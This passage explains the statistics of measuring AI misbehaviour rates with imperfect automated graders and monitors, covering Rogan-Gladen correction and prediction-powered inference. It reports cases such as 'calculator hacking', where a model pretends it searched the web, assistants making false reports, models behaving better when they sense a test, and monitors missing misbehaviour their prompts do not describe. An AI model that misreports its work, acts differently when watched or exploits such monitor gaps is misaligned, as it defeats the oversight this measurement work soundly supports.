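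If the share was 5%, the same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of about 1.0%, and about half of the flags in real use would be false alarms. The precision of 81% applies to real traffic only if deception is about as common there as in the dataset and the conversations are about as hard to judge. The two figures also combine several types of deception, while the simulation has a separate grader for each category, so they don't show the error rate of any one grader.

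OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes early results from the simulation, among them an estimate that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate the harassment policy. That is about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs. If the grader had a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, false alarms would account for about a fifth of those, so the last two decimal places mean little without the grader's error rate. OpenAI warned that traffic and evaluation pipelines change over time, and that the original contexts are hard to reconstruct. It used the estimates mainly to check for large increases, a more modest use that they support better.

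Later cards describe specific false alarms. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI investigated the model's lower score for hateful content on a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The flagged replies came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and OpenAI's policies allow such translations. OpenAI also said in that card that its process for removing identifying information might be causing false positives for fabricated facts, and might affect GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently. Fabricated facts has the highest rate in the table above, and that study also used de-identified conversations, so some of the 322 may be false alarms of the same kind. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI attributed some of the errors on a test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) to "grader issues".

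These cases show that OpenAI examines surprising results and publishes what it finds. But people are more likely to investigate a rate that looks too high than one that looks about right, so false alarms could go unnoticed for longer in a category whose rate looks normal.

### Using the same grader before and after release

The forecasts were fairly accurate. OpenAI's research summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the measured rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would have been about 15 or 7 per 100,000. The researchers finalized the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

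This is good evidence that simulated conversations resemble real ones, but it does not test the graders, because the same graders produced both numbers. Suppose a behaviour never occurs and its grader wrongly fires on 10 turns per 100,000. The forecast and the measured rate would both be 10, so the error would be zero. The error would also be zero if the grader missed nine cases out of ten. If the true rate was 50 per 100,000 before and after release, both measurements would be 5.

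Shared false alarms can also hide a bad forecast. Suppose the true rate is 1 per 100,000 in simulation and 10 per 100,000 after release, so the forecast is wrong by a factor of ten. If the grader adds 10 false alarms per 100,000 to each, the rates become about 11 and 20, and the forecast appears to be wrong by a factor of only 1.8. This did not happen for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the measured rate was 35.2. False alarms in the simulated traffic can't have exceeded 1.7 per 100,000, too few to hide the error.

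Williams and colleagues state that their rates refer to the outputs of fixed measurement procedures that "may be imperfect". This is easier to miss in a companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), which uses rates from private traffic as "ground truth" for testing whether a public collection of conversations gives similar results. That ground truth consists of labels from an automated grader, so the test measures how well one set of automated labels predicts another.

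In a separate comparison of models from several companies, Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that their OpenAI judge may be "marking its own homework". They repeated the comparison with a judge based on o3, and the ranking of 15 models barely changed. The ranking is therefore less likely to depend on a quirk of one judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and may share the first judge's preferences. Testing the graders themselves would require people to label a sample of the turns without seeing the graders' verdicts.

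### Four claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "The auditor fired on 3%" | The number of flags, with the pool, rubric and cut-off |
| "About 3% show the behaviour" | Human labels on a random or weighted sample |
| "This transcript shows it" | People who have read that transcript |
| "The behaviour is absent" | High sensitivity to every form of the behaviour, in conditions where it would appear |

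A developer needs no human labels to report that "the auditor fired on 3%", because this is only a count of flags. OpenAI made a similar claim in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, reporting that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra "received roughly half as many flags" for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The wording is careful, and anyone who reads it as half as much misbehaviour has to assume that the monitor errs in much the same way on both models.

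The 400 human labels support the claim **"about 3% show the behaviour"** only as a range. Twelve of the 400 were positive under the developer's own rulings, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 5.2%. Correcting the firing rate with the labelled sample may narrow that interval.

Showing that a behaviour is uncommon takes less evidence, because the developer needs to know only the auditor's sensitivity. The earlier limit of 4.5% on the base rate assumed a sensitivity of 67%. If sensitivity is 39%, the lower end of its interval, the base rate could be as high as 7.7%. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 misbehaved more often than earlier models but that "the absolute number remains low". Whether low firing rates justify such a statement depends on how many cases the graders miss. If they catch one case in ten,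 the true rate could be ten times the firing rate.

Neither a firing rate nor a good agreement figure can establish that a particular transcript shows the behaviour. In the running example, a flag is correct about two times in three, but at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 it is correct about 6% of the time. If a person with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.98 then reads the flagged transcript and says it shows the behaviour, the probability that it does rises from 6% to 72%. If a second such person also says yes, the probability rises to 99%.

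So a developer may need more than one reader to check a single transcript before publishing an accusation about it. The calculation assumes that the auditor and both readers make independent mistakes, so the true probability would be lower if all three made the same mistake because of a misleading log entry.

**"The behaviour is absent."** This claim needs the strongest evidence. The auditor in the example can't support it alone, because it would flag about 103 transcripts even if the assistant never made a false report. People would have to read and reject all of those flags, and the auditor could still have missed some false reports. If it misses each one independently with probability one third, the chance that it would miss all of three false reports is about 4%. The developer could then be fairly confident that the pool contains fewer than three false reports, but not that it contains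 none.

Assuming independence is optimistic here, because an auditor may miss every instance of a form of misbehaviour that its prompt doesn't describe. OpenAI tested this with the monitor for its internal coding agents. The monitor was run on 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labelled as severity 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, and it rated them 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. The researchers then removed the relevant category from the monitor's prompt to imitate misbehaviour that nobody had thought of. The monitor still rated 95% of severity 3 cases as at least severity 2, but fewer than half as severity 3. People mainly review transcripts rated 3 or 4, so under the current process they would probably not see many of these cases.

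Williams and colleagues also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real traffic and found none. They calculated that this rules out any new kind with a rate of about 3 or more per 100,000 turns. The calculation assumes that their audit always detects a kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. They say the audit would have found calculator hacking, which was relatively common, but call this limited evidence of its sensitivity. If the audit detected only half of all occurrences and still needed to detect ten to identify a new kind, the threshold would double to about 6 per 100,000.

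A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Transformer quotes Apollo, which tested GPT-6 Astra, as saying that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment, given how often it seemed aware of the evaluation. Perfect labels would not solve this, because the transcripts would not contain the misbehaviour.

Deployment simulation makes tests harder for a model to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of conventional evaluations. Finding no flags in simulated traffic is therefore better evidence than finding none in an artificial scenario. But OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles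 100 million messages a day, a behaviour just below that limit would occur almost 500 times a day.

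## How to correct a firing rate with a labelled sample

The developer in the running example has the auditor's verdicts on all 10,000 transcripts and human labels on 400 of them. The firing rate of 3% is exact for this pool, but it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. The human labels avoid the auditor's errors, but with only 400 of them, the rate at which people would give the positive label across the pool could be anywhere from about 1.7% to 5.2%. Several statistical methods combine a large set of cheap, error-prone labels with a small set of careful ones. All of them estimate how often people would give the positive reference label, so mistakes in the reference labels remain in the corrected rate.

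### Rogan-Gladen

The firing rate is the sum of correct flags and false alarms. Collecting the terms that contain the base rate gives

firing rate = (1 − specificity) + base rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Solving for the base rate gives

base rate = (firing rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the running example, it gives (0.03 + 0.9897 − 1) / (0.6667 + 0.9897 − 1) = 0.0197 / 0.6564 = 0.030. The corrected rate is still 3% because the auditor's 4 misses and 4 false alarms in the validation sample cancel out.

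*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that an auditor's errors cancel out at only one base rate. That rate is the false-alarm rate divided by the sum of the false-alarm and miss rates, or 0.0103 / (0.0103 + 0.3333) = 3.0% for this auditor. The firing rate is too high when the behaviour is rarer than that and too low when it is more common.

Now suppose the developer runs the same auditor on 10,000 transcripts from a second assistant, and it flags 100. If the auditor's error rates are the same, the estimated base rate is (0.01 − 0.0103) / 0.6564, or −0.05%. A base rate can't be negative. The estimate falls below zero because the auditor would flag about 103 of 10,000 clean transcripts, so the developer can't tell these 100 flags from false alarms. The second assistant may still make some false reports, since both error rates are uncertain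 and the 95% interval reaches up to about 1.5%.

Reporting the negative estimate as zero is reasonable for one model. A developer who averages over many models or behaviours should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zero pushes the average up.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the sensitivity or specificity. With yes counted as 1 and no as 0, the formula is

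estimated rate = auditor's rate on all transcripts + average of (human label − auditor's verdict) in the validation sample

Each miss in the validation sample adds 1 to the sum of differences, and each false alarm subtracts 1. With 4 of each, the average difference is zero and the estimate is 3%. With 6 misses and 4 false alarms, the average difference would be 2/400, or 0.5 percentage points, and the estimate would be 3.5%.

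Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the auditor is, provided that the validation sample is drawn at random from the same pool. An auditor that never fires would have a rate of zero and an average difference of 12/400, so the estimate would again be 3%, which is the human rate.

A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the human rate in the sample and adds a chosen fraction of the difference found by subtracting the auditor's rate in the sample from its rate in the pool. A fraction of 1 gives the basic method, and 0 ignores the auditor. In the running example, the best fraction is about 0.63. For yes-or-no labels, Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, no standard method has a smaller variance than the optimally tuned version.

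They also give an equally precise method that is easier to calculate by hand. It multiplies the share of flagged transcripts by the precision, multiplies the share of unflagged transcripts by the fraction of them that are positive, and adds the two results. Here the estimate is 0.03 × 8/12 + 0.97 × 4/388 = 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03.

### Stratified labelling

This formula treats flagged and unflagged transcripts separately, so the developer can choose how many of each to label. A random sample of 400 would contain only about 12 flagged transcripts. Suppose the developer instead randomly draws 100 of the 300 flagged transcripts and 300 of the 9,700 unflagged ones. People confirm 67 of the 100 flagged transcripts and find 3 false reports among the 300 unflagged ones (these counts are also invented).

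If 67% of the 300 flagged transcripts are positive, that makes 201. If 1% of the 9,700 unflagged transcripts are positive, that adds 97. The total is 298 of 10,000, or about 3.0%.

All these methods give about 3.0% here, so the developer can choose between them on precision. These are approximate 95% half-widths for 400 labels:

| Method | Sample | Half-width in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 400 at random | 1.7 |
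| Rogan-Gladen | 400 at random | 2.0 |
| Prediction-powered, basic | 400 at random | 1.4 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 400 at random | 1.3 |
| Stratified | 100 flagged, 300 unflagged | 1.1 |

### Why a correction can be worse than no auditor

The Rogan-Gladen interval is wider than the one from the human labels alone, even though the method uses 10,000 more verdicts. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

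variance = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − b)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + b² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here *f* is the firing rate on *n* transcripts, *b* is the estimated base rate, Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of positive and negative labels (12 and 388). Uncertainty about the firing rate alone would give a half-width of 0.5 points, about specificity alone 1.5 points, and about sensitivity alone 1.2 points. The combined half-width is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 2.0 points.

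The method uses the 400 labels only to estimate the auditor's error rates, and doesn't use the 12 positives among them as direct evidence of the true rate. It then divides by 0.656, which enlarges every error by about half. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large random samples from the same pool, the variance of basic prediction-powered inference is never larger than that of Rogan-Gladen, and equals it only if the auditor is perfect.

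Lee and colleagues also work out when their correction beats human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the unlabelled pool is unlimited, both must exceed about 85% at a base rate of 50% and, by their formula, about 97% at a base rate of 3%. The auditor in the example catches only two thirds of false reports, so its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1.0% to about 0.6% for the correction to beat human labels alone.

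Lee and colleagues tested seven language models as judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough to meet the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

With stratified labelling, the three misses account for 94% of the variance in the estimate, and the 100 labels on flagged transcripts account for the other 6%. Each unflagged transcript in the sample represents about 32 in the pool, while each flagged one represents 3, so a fourth miss would have raised the estimate from 298 to about 330. Even the best split of 400 labels, about 50 flagged and 350 unflagged, would leave the half-width at about 1.1 points. The developer would need about 2,000 labels to reduce it to 0.5 points.

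With so few misses, a symmetric interval is also misleading. A method that allows for the skew gives roughly 2.3% to 4.8% for the stratified estimate, instead of 1.9% to 4.1%. If 1% of unflagged transcripts are positive, a sample of 300 has a 5% chance of containing none of them. The usual formula would then give 2.0% plus or minus 0.3 points, an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow.

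### How well the corrections work in simulations

Chen and colleagues simulated sets of 2,000 items with about 20 to 200 human labels and judges whose sensitivity and specificity ranged from 60% to 80%. Intervals around the judge's raw rate often missed the true rate by a wide margin. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should, and differed mainly in width. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from tuned prediction-powered inference.

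Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 unlabelled items and 200 labels. They tried true rates from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points. At every rate, their version of the Rogan-Gladen interval contained the true rate in close to the intended 95% of 10,000 repetitions.

These results don't show that the intervals would work for the running example. The lowest base rate that Chen and colleagues simulated is 10%. Lee and colleagues included base rates of 0% and 5%, but their coverage test always used 100 labelled positives, about eight times as many as the developer gets from its random sample.

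A weak judge may add little to a human-labelled sample, as a test on real votes from Chatbot Arena shows. Chen and colleagues used 10% of the votes in each of three comparisons (41 to 49 votes) as human labels. The tuned method's 90% intervals averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide, and Rogan-Gladen's averaged 0.76 to 0.96. By the standard approximation, the human votes alone would have given intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. Using only those votes would probably have done at least as well as the best correction, but the paper doesn't include this option in its comparison.

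### Which assumption the developer can defend

Chen and colleagues prefer prediction-powered methods, while Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen. Their mathematics is compatible, but they make different assumptions about where the labels come from. Chen and colleagues assume the labelled transcripts are a random sample of the pool. Lee and colleagues want a method that still works if the behaviour is more common in the labelled set than in the pool, as long as the auditor's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

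Suppose the developer's labels came from an older version of the assistant, which made false reports in 6% of transcripts. If the auditor's error rates were the same on that version, it would have fired on about 5.0% of those transcripts, so the average human-minus-auditor difference would be +1.0 percentage point. Adding that to the new version's 3% firing rate gives 4%. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives the correct 3%, because it takes only the error rates from the labelled sample.

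This also means that Rogan-Gladen can use a labelled set with a deliberately chosen mix of positives and negatives. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for the mix that minimises the interval's width. In the running example, the best mix is about 60 positives and 340 negatives, which would reduce the half-width from 2.0 to about 1.8 points. However, someone has to read the transcripts to find the positives, and at a base rate of 3%, finding 60 means reading about 2,000. The rule is more useful to a developer who has false reports from earlier work, if those are as hard to spot as the ones in the new pool.

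A developer that can draw a fresh random or stratified sample from the pool has little reason to use Rogan-Gladen. Otherwise, Rogan-Gladen may be the only option, and the result depends on the assumption that the auditor's error rates are the same in the pool as in the labelled data used to measure them.

### When sensitivity plus specificity is close to 1

If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the auditor flags positive and clean transcripts equally often, so the firing rate contains no information about the base rate and the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula is zero. If the sum is only slightly above 1, small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the corrected rate. Suppose an auditor catches only 10% of false reports and fires on 3% of transcripts. The corrected rate is 22% if its false-alarm rate is 1%, and 12.5% if its false-alarm rate is 2%. A sample of 400 is too small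 to distinguish reliably between those two false-alarm rates.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) recommends reporting the correction's denominator, Youden's J, with a confidence interval before trusting any corrected figure. Tuned prediction-powered inference works better when J is low, because the best weight for the auditor's labels falls towards zero and the estimate then relies mostly on the human labels.

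### Corrected rates below zero

A few labelling errors can also ruin the correction when an auditor's J is high. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, had four language models recommend films, toys and local businesses, and measured how often they suggested items that weren't in the catalogue. A language model judge compared each title with eight catalogue entries and flagged it if it found no match. For films, the judge flagged 0.6%, 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.7% of the four models' suggestions. After the Rogan-Gladen correction, three of the four rates were negative.

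The published figures point to the judge's false-alarm rate as the cause, whereas Ravikumar blames the small number of human labels for missing films, of which there were only three. The figures imply that people labelled 43 film titles and found 40 of them in the catalogue, and that the judge wrongly flagged one of those 40. The resulting false-alarm rate of 2.5% is higher than three of the four raw rates.

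A false-alarm rate of 2.5% is impossible for a model with a total flag rate of 0.6%, unless the judge errs differently on different models' titles. The sampling may explain the excess. Ravikumar sampled titles the judge had matched and titles it had not matched separately, so flagged titles were probably much more common in the labelled set than in the pool. An error rate calculated without weights would then be too high. The three missing films are the only evidence of how often the judge catches invented ones. It caught all three, which is consistent with a sensitivity anywhere from about 44% to 100%.

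For toys, the labelled set contained 41 missing items and 37 real ones, and the correction worked better. It changed the range of the four models' rates from 49–61% to 44–65%.

In the same study, Ravikumar selected the judge by its net bias, the difference between the rate it reports and the human rate on the same items. This is the adjustment in prediction-powered inference with the opposite sign. A common fuzzy-matching rule had an F1 score of 0.86, close to the judge's 0.90, but it overstated the share of items in the catalogue by 14 points, while the judge understated it by 4. Net bias is therefore more relevant than F1 when choosing an auditor to measure a rate. But net bias also depends on the base rate. The auditor in the running example has no net bias at 3%, but would overstate a base rate of 1% by 0.7 points.

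### No flags at all

Suppose the auditor flags none of 10,000 transcripts from a third assistant. Under the rule of three, if something happened in none of *n* independent cases, its rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The chance of seeing no cases at a rate *r* is (1 − *r*) to the power *n*, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. The assistant's long-run firing rate is therefore below about 0.03%. With a sensitivity of 67%, its base rate would be below 0.045%.

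The developer shouldn't accept this result yet. On 10,000 clean transcripts, the auditor should have raised about 100 false alarms, and the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a base rate of −1.6%. The absence of flags suggests the auditor behaves differently on these transcripts. Perhaps they have a new format that it can't read, or the step that extracts its verdicts has failed. In either case, the sensitivity of 67% no longer applies. The developer can test this by adding some known false reports and checking whether the auditor flags them.

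Human labels provide a weaker limit on the base rate that doesn't depend on the auditor. If people read 400 random transcripts from the third assistant and find no false reports, the rule of three puts the base rate below 0.75%. By the same rule, if the 300 unflagged transcripts in the stratified sample had contained no misses, up to 1% of all 9,700 unflagged transcripts, or 97, could still have been positive.

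### Comparing two models

Two models' uncorrected firing rates can differ only because the auditor makes more errors on one model than on the other. Suppose two assistants both make false reports in 3% of transcripts, and the auditor catches two thirds of those for each. The second assistant often describes its work in a way that confuses the auditor, so the auditor's false-alarm rate is 2% for that assistant and 1% for the first. The auditor then fires on about 3% of the first assistant's transcripts and 4% of the second's. With 10,000 transcripts each, that is about 300 flags against 400, a gap too large to be chance. Collecting more transcripts would make the difference look more certain without correcting it.

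Unequal error rates can also hide a difference between assistants. Suppose the second assistant makes false reports in 4.5% of transcripts, but phrases them so vaguely that the auditor catches only 44% of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the auditor fires on 3% of each assistant's transcripts.

Correcting both rates with the first assistant's error rates doesn't solve this. The correction subtracts the same false-alarm rate from both and divides by the same J, so a false difference of 1 point becomes 1.5 points.

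Fiedler tested this kind of reuse on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. Judges saw the reasoning of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, without the final answers, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler estimated each judge's error rates from Qwen's answers alone and applied them to both models. With Mistral Large as judge, the results were:

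| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| Judge's raw rate | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 points |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 points |

Gemma was more accurate than Qwen, but the judge accepted only 75% of Gemma's correct answers, compared with 99% of Qwen's. The raw rates therefore ranked the models in the wrong order, and the correction made the error much larger. The 95% interval for the corrected difference, −49 to −19 points, did not contain the true difference. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same wrong order, with a corrected difference of −22 points.

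Some of the judge's decisions that were counted as errors may have been reasonable, because the judge assessed the reasoning and the answer key covers only the final answer. But this doesn't help someone who wants to know the accuracy.

Separate labels for each model helped, but only partly. With Rogan-Gladen, the interval for the difference ran from −64 to +53 points. Tuned prediction-powered inference gave an estimate of +15 points, which put the models in the right order, but its interval of 6 to 24 points excluded the true difference of 4.8.

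### Which error rates have to match

Fiedler suggests checking whether J differs between the models before reusing error rates. For rare behaviours, this check can miss the most important change. Fiedler's formula for the bias in the new model's corrected rate is

bias = [base rate × change in sensitivity − (1 − base rate) × change in specificity] / J

The changes are the new model's values minus those of the labelled model, and J belongs to the labelled model. In the running example, a fall of half a percentage point in specificity adds 0.97 × 0.005 / 0.656, or 0.7 points, to an estimate of 3%. Sensitivity would have to rise by 16 points to have the same effect. If sensitivity rose as much as specificity fell, J would stay the same but the estimate would be wrong, so the developer should compare the false-alarm rates directly.

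Fiedler's own results on engineering questions show the problem. With Mistral Large as judge, the interval for the difference in J included zero, so the suggested check did not clearly indicate a problem. But specificity was 16 points lower on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's, and the shared correction put Gemma 21 points ahead when its true lead was about 1 point.

Error rates can also change between subjects, even with the same judge and the same judged model. Mistral Large correctly rejected 64% of Gemma's wrong answers in engineering, 51% in mathematics, 35% in biology and 28% in law. A developer that validated its auditor on coding sessions has little reason to expect the same error rates on customer support.

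When the auditor is updated, the developer can run the new version on the transcripts that people have already labelled. This requires no new labels if the pool is the same and nobody used those transcripts to tune the new version. A new assistant or a new type of task requires fresh labels.

Comparing two assistants takes many labels because the uncertainty in both rates affects the comparison. With 400 stratified labels per assistant and results like those above, each rate has a half-width of 1.1 points, and the difference between them has a half-width of about 1.6. Even 800 labels in total couldn't reliably distinguish an assistant that makes false reports in 3% of transcripts from one that does so in 4%.

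### A complete application

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, used the Rogan-Gladen correction on a question with both rare and common positives. They compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals, partly to find out how often two reviewers of the same paper make the same criticism. There were 65,704 pairs of criticisms, too many to label by hand, so GPT-5.4 judged whether the two criticisms in each pair were similar.

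They first assembled 164 pairs with human labels. GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs, a sensitivity of 87.1%, and wrongly called 3 of the 94 other pairs similar, a specificity of 96.8%. The corrected rate is therefore (raw rate − 0.032) / 0.840. Here are the results for criticisms by different reviewers:

| Reviewers | Raw rate | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0.0% to 7.7% |
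| A person and an AI model | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3% to 9.0% |
| Two AI models | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2% to 25.4% |

The correction nearly halves the rate for two people but hardly changes the rate for two AI models. This judge's misses and false alarms cancel out when the rate is about 20%, which is close to the rate for the AI models. At lower rates, most of its errors are false alarms.

Kim and colleagues calculated the intervals with a bootstrap that resampled whole papers. In each of its 10,000 repetitions, they also drew a new sensitivity and specificity at random to account for the small size of the labelled set. They set negative estimates to zero.

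The study's main conclusion, that AI reviewers repeat each other more than people do, holds with or without the correction. The size of the gap is much less certain. AI reviewers overlap about 3.5 times as often as people in the raw rates and about six times as often after correction, but this increase depends on three false alarms in the labelled set. With two, the ratio would have been 4.8, and with four it would have been 9.4.

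Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the labelled set contains no pairs of human criticisms, so they had to assume that the judge's error rates also apply to those pairs. This assumption may not hold, because the labelled set seems to contain a larger share of pairs that are hard to judge. In 27 of its 94 dissimilar pairs (29%), the two criticisms concerned the same part of the paper but made different points. Such pairs are probably the easiest to mistake for similar ones, and according to the judge's labels, they make up only about 9% of dissimilar pairs between two human reviewers.

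If all three false alarms came from those 27 pairs, the false-alarm rate for two human reviewers would be about 1% instead of 3.2%. The human reviewers' corrected overlap would then be 5.8%, close to the raw rate, and AI models would overlap about 3.6 times as often as people. Labelling a few hundred random pairs of human criticisms would show which false-alarm rate is right.
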